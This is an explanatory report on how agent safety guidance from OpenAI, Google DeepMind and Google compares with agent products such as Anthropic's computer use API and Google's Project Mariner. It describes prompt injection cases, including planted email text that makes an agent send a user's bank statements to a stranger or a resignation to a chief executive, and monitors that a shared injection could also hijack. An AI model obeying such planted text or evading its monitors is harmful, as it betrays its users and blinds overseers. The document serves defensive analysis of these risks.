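# Agent safety guidance and the agent products developers launched, 2024 to 2025

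## What OpenAI's 2023 white paper asked agent developers to do

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and taking actions itself. While a chatbot can tell someone which flights leave on Friday, an agent can also fill in the passenger's details and buy the ticket. Between October 2024 and late 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft released agents that browse the web, make purchases, send email or run code for their users. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had published a white paper on agent safety in December 2023, ten months before the first of these launches.

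Definitions of "agent" differ from field to field. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 widely used agents and noted that most definitions include autonomy, goals and long, complex tasks. The survey included only products that could make at least three tool calls on their own. A tool call is a model's request to use an outside program, such as a web browser.

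### Computer use, confirmation prompts and prompt injection

Many agents operate software as a person does, by reading the screen and using a cursor and keyboard, which developers call computer use. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), the announcement of the model behind the company's first browsing agent, describes it as a loop. The system takes a screenshot and adds it to the model's input. The model works out a next step from that screenshot, the earlier ones and the user's instruction. It then issues an action, such as a click or typed text, and a new screenshot shows the result. The loop repeats until the model judges that it has finished or needs something from the user.

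Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, gives an example in which the model has to save a picture of a cat to the desktop. The model first outputs a request for a left click at a pair of screen coordinates, to open the browser. Later it requests a click near the top of the screen, the typed words "pictures of cats" and a new screenshot. The model has no direct connection to the machine. The developer's program carries out each request and sends back the screenshot, so it can also hold a click until a person approves it.

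A confirmation prompt is a pause in which the agent asks the user to approve an action before taking it. OpenAI trained its computer-using model to ask before finalising anything with outside effects, such as submitting an order or sending an email, so that the user can check the work while it is still reversible.

Prompt injection is text in a web page, email or file that an agent follows as if it were the user's instruction. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives two examples. In one, a user asks an agent to research apartments, and text planted in a listing causes it to recommend that listing regardless of the user's criteria. In the other, a user asks an agent to answer overnight emails, and text in one of them causes it to find the user's bank statements and send them to a stranger.

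Attackers could once succeed by simply editing a Wikipedia article to include direct orders to any AI model that visited. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective attacks now resemble the tricks fraudsters play on office staff. One email, disguised as a routine follow-up about a restructuring, succeeded in half of the tests. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes another attack, which the company's automated attacker found. The user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a planted email while writing it and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI considers a complete solution to prompt injection unlikely.

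### Three parties and a plane ticket

In the white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI proposed seven practices for keeping agents safe and holding someone accountable when agents cause harm. They treated being an agent as a matter of degree. A system has more "agenticness" if it pursues harder goals, works in more complex surroundings, copes better with the unexpected and needs less supervision. A car that drives itself under certain conditions has more of it than one that needs a hand on the wheel throughout. They expected the need for precautions to increase with agenticness.

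"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" distinguishes three parties. The model developer trains the model. The system deployer builds and runs the product that uses it, which includes writing the model's standing instructions, connecting its tools and supplying the interface. The user gives the agent a task. These roles can overlap. If a software firm builds a scheduling assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4 model, OpenAI is the model developer and also shares the role of deployer, since it runs part of the app's infrastructure. A company that sells an agent built on its own model is both model developer and system deployer.

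For example, a user who doesn't live in Japan might tell an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent might buy an expensive plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late to get a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable. The deployer could have blocked purchases that the user hadn't explicitly approved. The user could have chosen not to let a system known for errors make purchases, and even the airline could have required a human's consent. Because all of them could have prevented the purchase, each can blame the others, and the blame may fall on someone who had no reasonable way to prevent the loss.

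Shavit and colleagues propose that the parties agree in advance on which precautions each must take, so that after an accident it is possible to identify who skipped theirs. They want at least one person, company or other legal entity to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, and they say it cannot be the AI system alone. In *Practices for Governing Agentic Systems*, a talk to OpenAI's community forum, lead author Shavit (2024) cited a case in which Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about a discount. The court rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible.

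### Suitability, limits and approval

The white paper's first recommended practice is to evaluate whether an agent suits its task. Either the deployer or the user should test whether it works reliably in the conditions where it will be used. Long tasks make this difficult because small error rates compound. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete a fifty-step task without error only about 60% of the time. One option is to test the parts separately, as an early GPT-4 customer did when building an agent to troubleshoot cloud services, with separate tests for gathering information, calculating and reasoning. But an agent can pass all of those tests and still fail to chain the steps together, so Shavit and colleagues saw few better options than testing the whole agent in conditions as close as possible to real use.

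To satisfy this practice, a developer would test its agent on the kinds of task it was offered for, starting with high-risk actions such as payments, and tell users where they could rely on it. The developer would also test how much harm the agent could do if someone misused it. How much testing is "sufficient" remained an open question. The white paper described agent testing as so immature that deployers might have to rely more on other safeguards, especially human approval.

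The next practice is to limit what an agent may do, including by requiring the user's approval for some actions. Some decisions, such as a large and irreversible financial transaction, may be too important to delegate if there is even a small chance of error. The deployer should make the agent wait for the user's approval in these cases, and should block other actions entirely, such as controlling weapons. The paper also recommends a time-out, which stops an agent after a set period until a human has reviewed its work and reauthorised it. This guards against an agent that somebody started and forgot.

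A product that follows the white paper needs a list of actions that trigger a confirmation prompt, a list of tasks and sites the agent refuses, and a time limit. It also needs a way to stop the agent from getting around its restrictions. For example, an agent that is allowed to send email but not to buy anything could email someone and persuade them to make the purchase. Shavit and colleagues suggest letting the agent interact with the outside world only through channels the deployer monitors, but they concede that the sandboxes of the time (sealed-off environments for running software) might not contain a highly capable agent.

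Human approval is the harder problem, because users can approve an action meaningfully only if they understand what it will do, and every further prompt leaves less time for each. Shavit said in his talk that people who face too many requests stop examining them and approve everything, which defeats the purpose of asking. The white paper leaves open what practices would keep the review of high-cost actions from turning into a "rubber stamp". It mentions a minimum review time as one possibility but doesn't recommend it. It also leaves open how to give users enough context, whether some acts, such as forming a legal contract, should always need approval, and how to measure whether human oversight works. Evidence on human review came later, from coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code.

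Singapore's government has since taken up the problem. Guidance from its regulator IMDA calls for human approval at significant checkpoints, such as irreversible actions, and for regular audits of the oversight itself. The worry is automation bias, which the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, explains as over-trust in a system that has performed reliably in the past. If that is right, people will be more likely to approve an agent's requests without reading them carefully as the agent gets better.

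### Defaults and legibility

Users rarely spell out everything they want, so according to the white paper, the model developer should build in common-sense defaults. For example, the agent should assume that users would rather it did not spend their money, and it should prefer the least disruptive action that still achieves the goal. It should also recognize when it is unsure what the user meant and ask, especially if the answer would change its next action. Buying the plane ticket to Japan would have violated all of these defaults. A product meets this practice if it responds to a vague request by acting cautiously or asking a question, and if users can override most of its defaults by saying so.

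An agent that keeps asking the user questions becomes tiresome and may collect sensitive information. A better understanding of the user does not guarantee good behaviour either, since some models tailor their answers to the user's apparent beliefs. Shavit and colleagues did not settle which default should take priority when two conflict.

Legibility means that the user can see what the agent is doing and why. The white paper suggests that a deployer might show the user a ledger of the agent's actions, or its chain of thought, which is the text in which it reasons towards its next action, along with whatever its tools and other agents send it. A ledger does not hold the agent up as approval does, so it can cover many more actions. However, actions that the user can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval. An agent that lists a sent email in its history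 technically follows the practice, but the listing does little for the user, who cannot unsend the email.

Shavit and colleagues had more doubts about the chain of thought. Early research had found that models do not always rely on their written reasoning, so a user who reads it may gain a false sense of security. It can also run to thousands of words per action. Asking the agent to explain itself afterwards is no substitute, because the explanation is likely to be invented. They left open whether deployers should have to show the "internal monologue" at all, and OpenAI later withheld it, mentioning in its December 2025 post on Atlas that it does not disclose its agent's reasoning traces to outside users. The ledger is the better yardstick for a product, since Shavit and colleagues say that providing one may be "particularly important".

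### Monitoring, attribution and shutdown

Few people will read a long log, so the deployer or the user can set up a second AI model to read it for them. This monitor checks the agent's reasoning and actions against the user's goals, faster and more cheaply than a human reviewer could. A product that follows the practice runs the monitor while the agent works and has some way of acting on what it flags. In the white paper, the monitor supplements human approval. Automated approval goes further by having a second model, instead of the user, decide whether an action may go ahead. It comes up in the white paper only briefly, in a question about what human oversight would still be useful once AI monitoring is in place.

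Shavit called monitoring in many ways the most promising of the seven practices, but it is also the one that most clearly conflicts with commercial incentives. Using the same model as agent and monitor may double the cost of running the product, and the cost rises further if the monitor reasons at length about each output. A smaller monitor is cheaper but may miss what a larger agent does. Shavit and colleagues warned that deployers in competitive markets may therefore cut monitoring to undercut one another on price, and in his talk Shavit spoke of a possible race to the bottom. The white paper describes a similar pressure on firms that adopt agents. A software company that believes its rival is using unsupervised coding agents may feel forced to do the same, even though every firm would have preferred to go slower and avoid the security flaws.

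Besides costing money, a monitor can fail along with the agent. A prompt injection that hijacks the agent may also hijack a monitor that reads the same text, and then no one learns of the attack. A member of Shavit's audience suggested using another company's model as the monitor, and Shavit liked the idea, reasoning that more independent checks catch more errors. Monitoring can also reduce privacy, because the deployer may have to store sensitive data from the sessions it monitors.

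Attributability is meant to protect people who deal with somebody else's agent. If an agent defrauds someone, the victim needs a way to find the person behind it, and the prospect of being found may deter the fraud. Shavit and colleagues suggest giving each running agent a unique identifier, comparable to a business registration, with details of the accountable user. They would keep it optional in many settings to avoid surveillance, but a bank or shop could demand it before a high-stakes transaction. To comply, a product would have to give its agent a credential that outsiders can verify and criminals cannot easily fake. Industry practice is far from this. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the 30 agents in their index do not even disclose by default that they are AI.

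The last practice, interruptibility, is the ability to turn the agent off. The user should be able at any time to end the whole run or withdraw one kind of power, for example by revoking access to financial credentials. A task stopped partway should also be cleaned up. If an agent has invited two of five people to a meeting when the user halts it, those two need to be told that the meeting may not happen, and the white paper suggests that the agent prepare this fallback before it starts. Any other agents it has launched must stop too, and the agent must not be able to block or tamper with the shutdown. The white paper asks developers to place the instruction to shut down on request above every other goal, with a possible exception for cases such as a life-threatening emergency.

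The white paper also recommended that the deployer and the data centre operator, among others, be able to shut an agent down if the user cannot or will not. Both would need to know roughly which agents they are running, which would mean some loss of privacy. When a listener asked about undoing an agent's work, Shavit said that some actions cannot be reversed, so deployers should think about stopping an agent when they choose which actions to allow.

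### What the white paper left out, and its standing

None of the seven practices covers protecting an agent from hijacking. Shavit and colleagues acknowledge this and expect it to be a significant challenge that needs new practices. They mention prompt injection only as something a user might spot in a log and as a threat to monitors. Thirteen months later, OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the company's report on the risks and safeguards of its first browsing agent, listed prompt injections as one of three specific areas of risk, alongside harmful tasks and model mistakes.

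The white paper sets no standard for defending against prompt injection, so it cannot be used to fault a product's defences there. Deployers later used its older safeguards for this purpose too. In its January 2025 announcement, OpenAI listed user confirmations among its protections against both malicious websites and honest mistakes. Users then have to spot an action that an attacker has tried to make look normal, which is harder than spotting the mistaken purchase of a ticket to Japan.

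OpenAI also did not commit itself to the seven practices. "Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" offers them as "building blocks" for a baseline that society had yet to agree on, and often says only that deployers "could" take a step or that a step "may be important." A footnote to its description of the three parties says the paper does not prescribe how to allocate responsibility among them. More might fall on the user when the user is a doctor in a hospital, and more on the deployer when the product is a diagnostic app for consumers. The paper describes the practices as insufficient even for the AI systems of 2023.

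Shavit said that the white paper came from OpenAI's policy research team, which he likened to a think tank inside the company, concerned with how society should handle advanced AI. In the talk, posted in April 2024, he said he believed that no OpenAI system could yet start a transaction without a review. Alongside the paper, OpenAI offered grants of $10,000 to $100,000 for outside research on agents and how to make them safe. A product that departs from the white paper therefore breaks no promise, though it does depart from what the company's own staff thought prudent before there was a product to sell.

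### Four kinds of divergence

A divergence is a gap between guidance and product. It takes one of four forms, and they call for different evidence.

A practice is left out when the product launches without it. This is the hardest to establish because companies often don't disclose what they do. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries in their index. If a company publishes nothing about time-outs, its product may or may not have them, so the fair description is "not disclosed".

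A practice is weakened when a product implements it more narrowly than the guidance describes. Examples would be a ledger that records a summary of each session instead of the individual actions, or a stop button that leaves half-finished work behind.

A practice is withdrawn if the product had it at launch and the company later removed or relaxed it. Only a comparison over time can show this. The reason for the change also matters, because a company may drop a confirmation prompt after testing showed that it caught nothing, or because users found it annoying.

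A company passes a practice to someone else when it tells another party to carry it out. In its computer use documentation, Anthropic tells developers to isolate the model from sensitive data and to obtain their own users' consent, and it lets them decide whether a human confirms consequential actions. OpenAI likewise leaves the session and its permissions to the developer's application, and advises developers to ask for approval before making changes. This may be consistent with the white paper, since Shavit and colleagues assign approval mainly to the system deployer, and a developer who builds a product on someone else's model is one. But when the company runs the product itself, it can pass the practice only to the user, who can read a prompt or close a tab but cannot change how the agent works.

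## Anthropic's computer use API, October 2024

On 22 October 2024, ten months after OpenAI's white paper, Anthropic released computer use as a public beta. *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) describes it as a first for a frontier model, but still experimental and error-prone. Anthropic did not release a finished agent for consumers. It offered computer use through its API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude, and developers built their own agents with it. In the white paper's terms, Anthropic was the model developer and someone else was usually the system deployer.

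Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked from screenshots and returned actions for the developer's program to carry out. In *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) summed up this arrangement as "You provide the computer". Anthropic also published a demo that placed a chat window next to a Linux desktop running in a container, a sealed-off environment on the developer's own machine. Willison asked the demo to search his website for pelicans, and it succeeded on the first try. It could also install missing software, but it failed at a Sudoku.

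Earlier models could not reliably identify where to click on a screenshot. According to *Developing a computer use model*, Anthropic solved this by training Claude to count how many pixels the cursor has to travel. The training used a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and for safety the model had no internet access during training. The skill carried over to other software faster than the researchers had expected.

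### A score of 14.9%

Anthropic tested the model on OSWorld, a set of realistic tasks in desktop and web applications, and used scripts to check the results. The *Model Card Addendum*, its report on the new models' tests and risks, gives Claude a success rate of 14.9% when working from screenshots alone with 15 steps per task. The next-best AI system scored 7.8%, and people generally score 70 to 75%. With 50 steps, Claude reached 22%. At 15 steps, it did best on operating system tasks (54.2%) and worst on office software (7.7%) and workflows across several applications (7.9%). Office and multi-application tasks are closer to the work people would want to hand over.

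Those figures are now out of date. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 scored 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the test, according to R&D World (2026), which cites Anthropic's system card. Researchers have since built a harder test, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), whose tasks take an agent more than 250 steps on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the original. Most of the new tasks involve at least two applications or services. The AI company Vellum lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7% on this test under strict scoring and 77.9% under partial scoring.

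The 2024 model's weakness limited what an attacker could do with it but made accidents more likely. While Anthropic was filming its launch demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost all the footage. In another demonstration, it stopped working on a coding task to look at photos of Yellowstone National Park. Similar mistakes on a checkout page or in an email account would have mattered more. Claude also saw the screen as a series of screenshots, so it could miss a notification that appeared between them. Anthropic encouraged developers to begin with low-risk tasks.

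### Precautions as advice to developers

The instructions for the demo opened with a caution. Classmethod's *Claude Computer Useの開発における注意点をドキュメントから読み解く* (2024), a post from a Japanese software company, reproduces it as it stood the day after the launch. Anthropic suggested four precautions:

- Run the agent on a dedicated virtual machine (a simulated computer) or in a container, with minimal privileges, so that attacks and accidents cannot directly damage the main system.
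- Keep sensitive data, such as login details, away from the model.
- Restrict internet access to an allowlist, meaning a list of approved domains.
- Have a human confirm decisions with real consequences and anything that requires consent, such as payments, terms of service or cookies.

Anthropic also asked developers to inform their users of the risks and obtain their consent. It warned that Claude would sometimes follow commands in a web page or image even when they conflicted with the user's instructions.

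The last precaution on Anthropic's list is to ask the user for confirmation, and it covers more than the high-stakes or irreversible actions that "Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" mainly addressed. A developer who followed Anthropic's advice literally would also interrupt the user for cookie banners, which could lead users to approve requests without reviewing them, a risk the paper had warned about.

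The API did not require developers to use a virtual machine or to ask anyone before a purchase. In the caution, Anthropic asked developers to "consider" precautions, and in the addendum it "recommends" much the same ones. The entry *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)* in the AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of agents, lists "None" for customer and usage restrictions. Under monitoring and shutdown, it lists only Anthropic's recommendation to use virtual machines. It lists "Unknown" for controls against harm, which is too harsh, since Anthropic had described some of its own safeguards at launch.

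Even the demo covered only part of the list. Its container isolated the agent, but Classmethod pointed out that giving the container access to important files would bring back the risk of theft, and that developers had to limit internet access separately.

It was also hard to keep logins away from the model while having it do useful work, much of which requires a password. By September 2025, Anthropic's documentation told developers who needed Claude to log in to put the username and password in the prompt. It told them to read a guide to prompt injection first, because logging in increased the risk of injection causing harm. The documentation also included a sample program that stopped after ten rounds of actions. This resembles the white paper's time-out, but Anthropic's stated reason was to prevent endless loops and unexpected bills, and developers could raise or remove the limit.

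Anthropic left these practices to developers, as OpenAI did with its computer-use API in 2025. The white paper allows this, but users' safety then depends on how careful the developer is, and users may be unable to find out which precautions the developer took.

### What Anthropic did itself

Anthropic built internal test sets of prompt injection attacks and trained the model on adversarial interactions to help it resist them. The addendum describes the new models as better at recognizing such attempts, but gives no attack success rate to show how much better. It also defines prompt injection as an attack by a malicious user, and describes the improvement as applying to prompts "from a user". The main danger in computer use comes from third parties who plant text in web pages, and the addendum does not report how well the training carried over to those attacks.

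To limit misuse of computer use, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that detected when someone was using the feature and whether harm was occurring. Before the launch, the company's testers had looked for ways to abuse it. They identified mass account creation, mass content distribution, bypassing age checks and abusive form filling, but considered none of these risks imminent. According to an Anthropic help page, the company by default deletes screenshots from its servers within 30 days, and keeps them until then to help enforce its usage policy.

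With the US presidential election two weeks away, Anthropic monitored requests for election-related activity and added systems for "nudging" Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and using government websites. These systems come close to task restrictions, although a nudge is weaker than a refusal and Anthropic did not say how often the nudges worked. Unlike the four precautions, they did not depend on the developer.

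Some of these limits outlasted the election. Anthropic's current list of limitations still includes creating accounts, sharing content and impersonating people on social media, but it does not mention government websites or domain registration. Anthropic has not disclosed whether it withdrew those two restrictions or just stopped listing them.

### The argument for releasing early

Outside reactions on launch day were wary. The Stack added "badly" to the headline of *Anthropic's new AI model can control your computer*, and Engadget asked what could go wrong in *Anthropic is letting Claude AI control your PC* (2024). Willison called the safety and security concerns "very obvious" but noted that Anthropic had warned about them prominently. He later added that security researcher Johann Rehberger had hijacked the agent with a prompt injection.

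Anthropic released the beta despite the risks because it thought it better to introduce computer use while models still needed only AI Safety Level 2 safeguards than to add it for the first time to a much more dangerous model. It wanted to start dealing with the safety problems before the stakes were too high. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the safeguards a model needs depend on how dangerous it is. Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed only Level 2 safeguards, while Levels 3 and 4 are for models that present catastrophic risks, which computer use might make worse.

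The argument depends on computer use not itself pushing the model past Level 2. Anthropic considered three routes to catastrophe:

- For chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, it found that operating a computer adds little unless the model also has the relevant knowledge and skills.
- In cybersecurity, computer use might help novices run attack scripts, but Anthropic thought that people who needed this help would lack the knowledge to pose an extreme threat.
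- For autonomy, it already tested software engineering skills, and it did not think that clicking around a screen was an important step towards them.

The US and UK AI safety institutes tested the model before release, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, assessed it independently. According to the AI Agent Index, the outside testers reported results but did not say whether the model was appropriate to release. Still, this part of the argument seems sound, because an agent that fails about six out of seven ordinary computer tasks is unlikely to contribute much to a catastrophe.

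Safety Levels do not measure protection against most of what could go wrong in 2024. Anthropic said that its chief concerns about computer use were present-day harms. The policy does not count a stolen password or a fraudulent purchase as a catastrophe, so a model can be rated Level 2 even if its protection against both is poor.

The argument also concerns when to release computer use and leaves open how to release it. Anthropic could have launched on the same day but provided its own machine that could reach only approved sites, or required confirmation for payments. Developers would have had less freedom, and Anthropic might have learned less about what they wanted to build. Its launch posts do not discuss either option.

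There is some evidence that the early start helped. Rehberger's attack came to light while the agent was still too clumsy for most serious work, and by September 2025 Anthropic had added classifiers for prompt injection, which it had not mentioned in its October 2024 caution. But Anthropic already knew about prompt injection before the launch, so the beta did not uncover the problem, and it has not led to a solution. Anthropic still warns in its current documentation, in almost the same words as in 2024, that Claude will sometimes follow commands it finds in content. In its June 2026 system card, it rated Mythos 5 about as vulnerable to attacks on agents as two other recent Claude models. The argument for early release is a good reason to have started before models became dangerous, but it does little to justify leaving the main safeguards optional.

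### "Building effective agents"

Anthropic published its general guidance on agents, *Building effective agents* by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, in December 2024, two months after the computer use API. The post draws on the company's work with dozens of teams. It distinguishes workflows, which follow a path set in advance by code, from agents, in which the model directs its own steps. It mainly recommends using the simplest design that works, which may mean not building an agent at all. Because agents cost more and their errors can compound, Schluntz and Zhang recommend extensive testing in a sandbox along with "appropriate guardrails", a passage Willison (2024) quoted when the post appeared.

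The October launch partly matches this guidance. The demo came in a container, and users could watch the agent work, much as Schluntz and Zhang want developers to show an agent's planning steps. They also say that agents can pause for human feedback at checkpoints or when stuck, and that developers commonly cap the number of rounds. They call human review crucial even for code, which automated tests can check.

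But the post is an engineering guide, and its safety advice is vaguer than the warnings Anthropic released with the product. It does not mention prompt injection or list actions that need approval. Its one concrete example of a guardrail is a second model that screens users' requests, which would not catch an instruction hidden in a web page. Schluntz and Zhang also describe agents as ideal for "trusted environments". The open web is not a trusted environment, and one of Anthropic's launch examples had Claude gather data online to fill out a form. A computer-use agent without an allowlist falls outside the conditions they describe.

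Anthropic published a caution listing four precautions on the same day as the computer use beta, and the API enforced none of them. That caution is a fairer standard for the October product than "Building effective agents", which came later. Anthropic did not set out broader principles for safe agents until August 2025, in what it called an "early framework".

### What the current documentation adds

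Computer use is no longer in beta on Anthropic's own API. In its current documentation, Anthropic lists the same four precautions and still only asks developers to "consider" them. The main addition is a set of prompt injection classifiers, on by default, that scan what the computer use tool returns, such as screenshots. When they flag a possible attack, they steer the model to check whether the instruction came from the user.

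In September 2025 the documentation described a stricter response, in which the classifiers steered the model to ask the user for confirmation before its next action. The current wording doesn't require the model to ask anyone. If the behaviour changed too, Anthropic has weakened a confirmation prompt, though the documentation doesn't explain the change and the new check may work just as well.

The classifiers also avoid the cost that Shavit and colleagues feared would lead deployers to cut monitoring. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (May 2026) says that they add no charge and almost no delay. At that time, they ran only for developers who used Anthropic's official tool. Many developers define their own screenshot and click tools instead, and their agents did not have this protection unless Anthropic extended it to them.

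In the same post, Anthropic calls human confirmation of high-stakes actions "the single most effective mitigation against prompt injection", however well the classifiers perform, but it still leaves this to developers. Its software development kit now runs an approval check if the developer supplies one. The check has become easier to get wrong because Claude can now return several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and another click. A developer who asks for approval only once per response could let a whole purchase through, so the documentation advises checking before each action.

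Developers can ask Anthropic's support team to turn the classifiers off. Anthropic offers this because the extra protection does not suit every product. Its example is an agent that runs without a human in the loop, though such an agent also has nobody watching who might notice an attack.

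## Google's Project Mariner, December 2024

Anthropic left most of the safeguards on computer use to the developers who built on Claude. Google ran its first browsing agent, Project Mariner, itself, so it was both the model developer and the system deployer. It also had guidance from its own researchers. In April 2024, eight months before Mariner, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) discussed how an assistant that acts for people should treat its user and everyone else.

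### An assistant that avoids surprises

Most of the paper's 57 authors worked at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, or at Google Research. The paper covers subjects from companionship to climate change, and only a few passages deal with what an assistant may do without asking. It gives the assistant "bounded autonomy", meaning the assistant can choose its own steps towards the user's goals but should not set its own goals.

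Within those bounds, the assistant should act as the user expects, which is a stricter requirement than following instructions. If the user would find its plan surprising, it should check in first. Check-ins at key decision points also let the user correct a long task before it goes too far wrong. In one example, a user wants to book a restaurant table. The assistant asks about cuisine, location and time, looks at the user's calendar, searches the web and asks which option the user prefers. It then fills in the restaurant's web form and submits it without a further prompt.

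OpenAI's white paper had mainly based the need for approval on how serious an error would be, while Gabriel and colleagues base it on whether an action would surprise the user. The two rules often agree, and both would have stopped the unwanted purchase of a plane ticket to Japan. But if the user had asked for the ticket, the purchase would not surprise them, and only OpenAI's rule would clearly require confirmation. The surprise rule also requires the assistant to predict what its user expects, an ability that Gabriel and colleagues themselves doubt. Their chapter on safety warns that assistants may be unable to represent how a user expects to benefit.

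They say less about outright limits. Drawing on the theory that complex systems inevitably have accidents, they suggest restricting how much AI systems do on their own and how fast those systems interact. They also warn that an update might let an assistant make payments, or phone people in a synthetic version of the user's voice, while the user still thinks of it as the older, weaker product. Without checks, such an update could bypass the user's consent.

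Unlike the white paper, "The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" treats prompt injection as a threat to the agent itself. Gabriel and colleagues expect the damage to grow as assistants gain access to the internet and other software. They recommend that developers attack their own systems to find weaknesses, monitor them after release and be able to disable them quickly. They do not list actions that always need approval or tasks an assistant should refuse, so a product could follow their advice in many ways.

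### A prototype for trusted testers

In December 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and two Google DeepMind leaders announced Mariner as an early research prototype in *Introducing Gemini 2.0*. It was an experimental Chrome extension, open only to "trusted testers". It could read a page's text, code, images and forms as well as the pixels on the screen. It scored 83.5% on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on real websites, but Google acknowledged that it was slow and not always accurate.

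Google described two safeguards that users would notice. Mariner could type, scroll and click only in the browser's active tab, and it asked for final confirmation before "certain sensitive actions", such as a purchase. Google gave no other examples and did not say whether the model was trained to ask or separate software paused the action. Still, asking before every purchase goes further than the surprise rule, because it covers purchases the user has requested.

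Google was also training the model to prioritize the user's instructions over any it found in emails, documents or websites. Pichai and his colleagues wrote that they were "working to ensure" this, and in the next sentence that it "prevents" exposure to fraud and phishing. They gave no attack success rate, and "working to ensure" is the more believable description.

### What the active tab did for supervision

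Mariner could act only in the active tab, the one the browser was displaying. Everything it clicked was therefore on a page in front of the user, who could not leave Mariner shopping in one tab while answering email in another.

Being able to watch Mariner work made up for a weakness of confirmation prompts, which help only if the system recognizes that an action is sensitive. If Mariner mistook a "buy now" button for a link to more details, it might not ask, but a user watching could see the order page appear. They could also notice errors that no prompt would cover, such as a shirt in the wrong size in the basket. In a prompt injection attack, they might see the agent leave the shop and open their email.

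The rule also kept the agent to one place at a time, and the prototype was slow, which gave the user more time to react. Both fit the suggestion by Gabriel and colleagues to limit autonomy and speed, although Google considered the slowness a flaw and expected it to improve soon.

However, the active-tab rule did not ensure that the user was watching the page on display. OpenAI's watch mode, introduced with Operator in January 2025, addressed this more directly by pausing the agent on sensitive sites when the user stopped watching. The active-tab rule also did not restrict which sites Mariner could visit, and the extension ran in the tester's own browser, where they might already be logged in to their email or bank.

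The rule was also inconvenient, because a person who has to watch a slow agent book a flight may save little time and has less reason to pay for the agent. Google dropped this form of supervision when it began charging for Mariner.

### Ten tasks in the cloud

On 20 May 2025, Android Authority's *You can finally try Google's AI tool that controls your Chrome browser* reported that Mariner could now work on several tasks at once and was available to Google AI Ultra subscribers. Google's *How to use Project Mariner*, an undated help page for this version, gives a maximum of ten tasks at once. The tasks ran on virtual machines instead of in the user's browser. The service was open to adults in the United States.

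When a user gave Mariner a task, such as a request for a flight from San Francisco to Singapore next Friday, it showed a live view of the site it was using and a written list of its steps. The user could take over, pause or cancel at any time. When Mariner needed an answer, it paused and placed the task under "Needs attention". A later browser extension also alerted users to such tasks, according to its listing, Google's *Project Mariner Companion*.

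Users could now see more of Mariner's work but were less likely to be watching when it made a mistake. Nobody can follow ten live views closely, so users would wait for Mariner to alert them. But if Mariner failed to recognize a purchase, it would also fail to alert them. The active tab had compensated for this weakness in 2024 because the mistake would have happened on the page in front of the user, whereas in the cloud version it could happen in any of nine views the user wasn't looking at.

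Google has withdrawn this practice. Its help page does not explain why, but the reason is fairly clear, since ten tasks cannot all run in the active tab.

The cloud version had some advantages. It ran the agent on a virtual machine, which was the first precaution Anthropic had recommended to its developers. Users could replay a task step by step, during or after the run, which is close to the ledger of actions that OpenAI's white paper proposed. If they taught Mariner a task by recording their screen and explaining what they were doing, it produced a list of steps that they could edit before running the task.

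Google listed three safeguards for the cloud version:

- Mariner aimed to ask for confirmation before certain tasks with significant consequences, such as accepting terms of service or finalizing a financial transaction.
- It was meant to recognize and refuse some prohibited requests, including some that broke Google's policy on the use of generative AI.
- On certain websites, or when a task called for a password or payment details, it could pause and ask the user to take over the browser.

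Takeover mode also had a privacy benefit. Anyone with the link could view a shared replay, but the screen was blank for the parts where the user had been in control.

Google did not promise that these safeguards would always work, and warned that Mariner "may not always prompt for confirmation" or recognize a prohibited task. It told users to supervise closely when a task was important, when they were logged in to a sensitive site or when a mistake could do harm, and to be ready to press pause or cancel. This advice is reasonable for one task, but it makes users responsible for supervision just after Google had removed the rule that made supervising easy. A subscriber who closely supervised every important task would give up much of the benefit of running ten.

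### Human controllers, limited powers, observable actions

In the same month, Google published a more practical guide than the 2024 ethics paper. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) concentrates on the risks that an agent may take actions its user did not want or reveal private data. Both can happen without an attacker. An agent told to "email Mike about the project update" may choose the wrong Mike, and one that misreads a button on a complicated website may buy something by accident.

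Their first principle is that every agent must have well-defined human controllers. The system must be able to distinguish its controllers' instructions from any other text it reads, and it should require explicit confirmation for critical or irreversible actions, such as deleting large amounts of data, authorizing a significant payment or changing security settings. The confirmation requirement is closer to OpenAI's rule about costly errors than to the surprise rule.

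The second principle is that an agent's powers must be limited, and the limits should change with the task. An agent helping with creative writing, for example, should not be able to delete files during that task. Willison called this a more sophisticated approach to agent permissions than he had seen before. Users should also be able to inspect and revoke the powers they have given an agent.

The third principle is that an agent's actions, and where feasible its planning, must be observable. Developers should log the agent's inputs, tool use and outputs, and ideally its intermediate reasoning. They should also label each action as either only reading information or changing something, so that people and automatic checks can tell the two apart.

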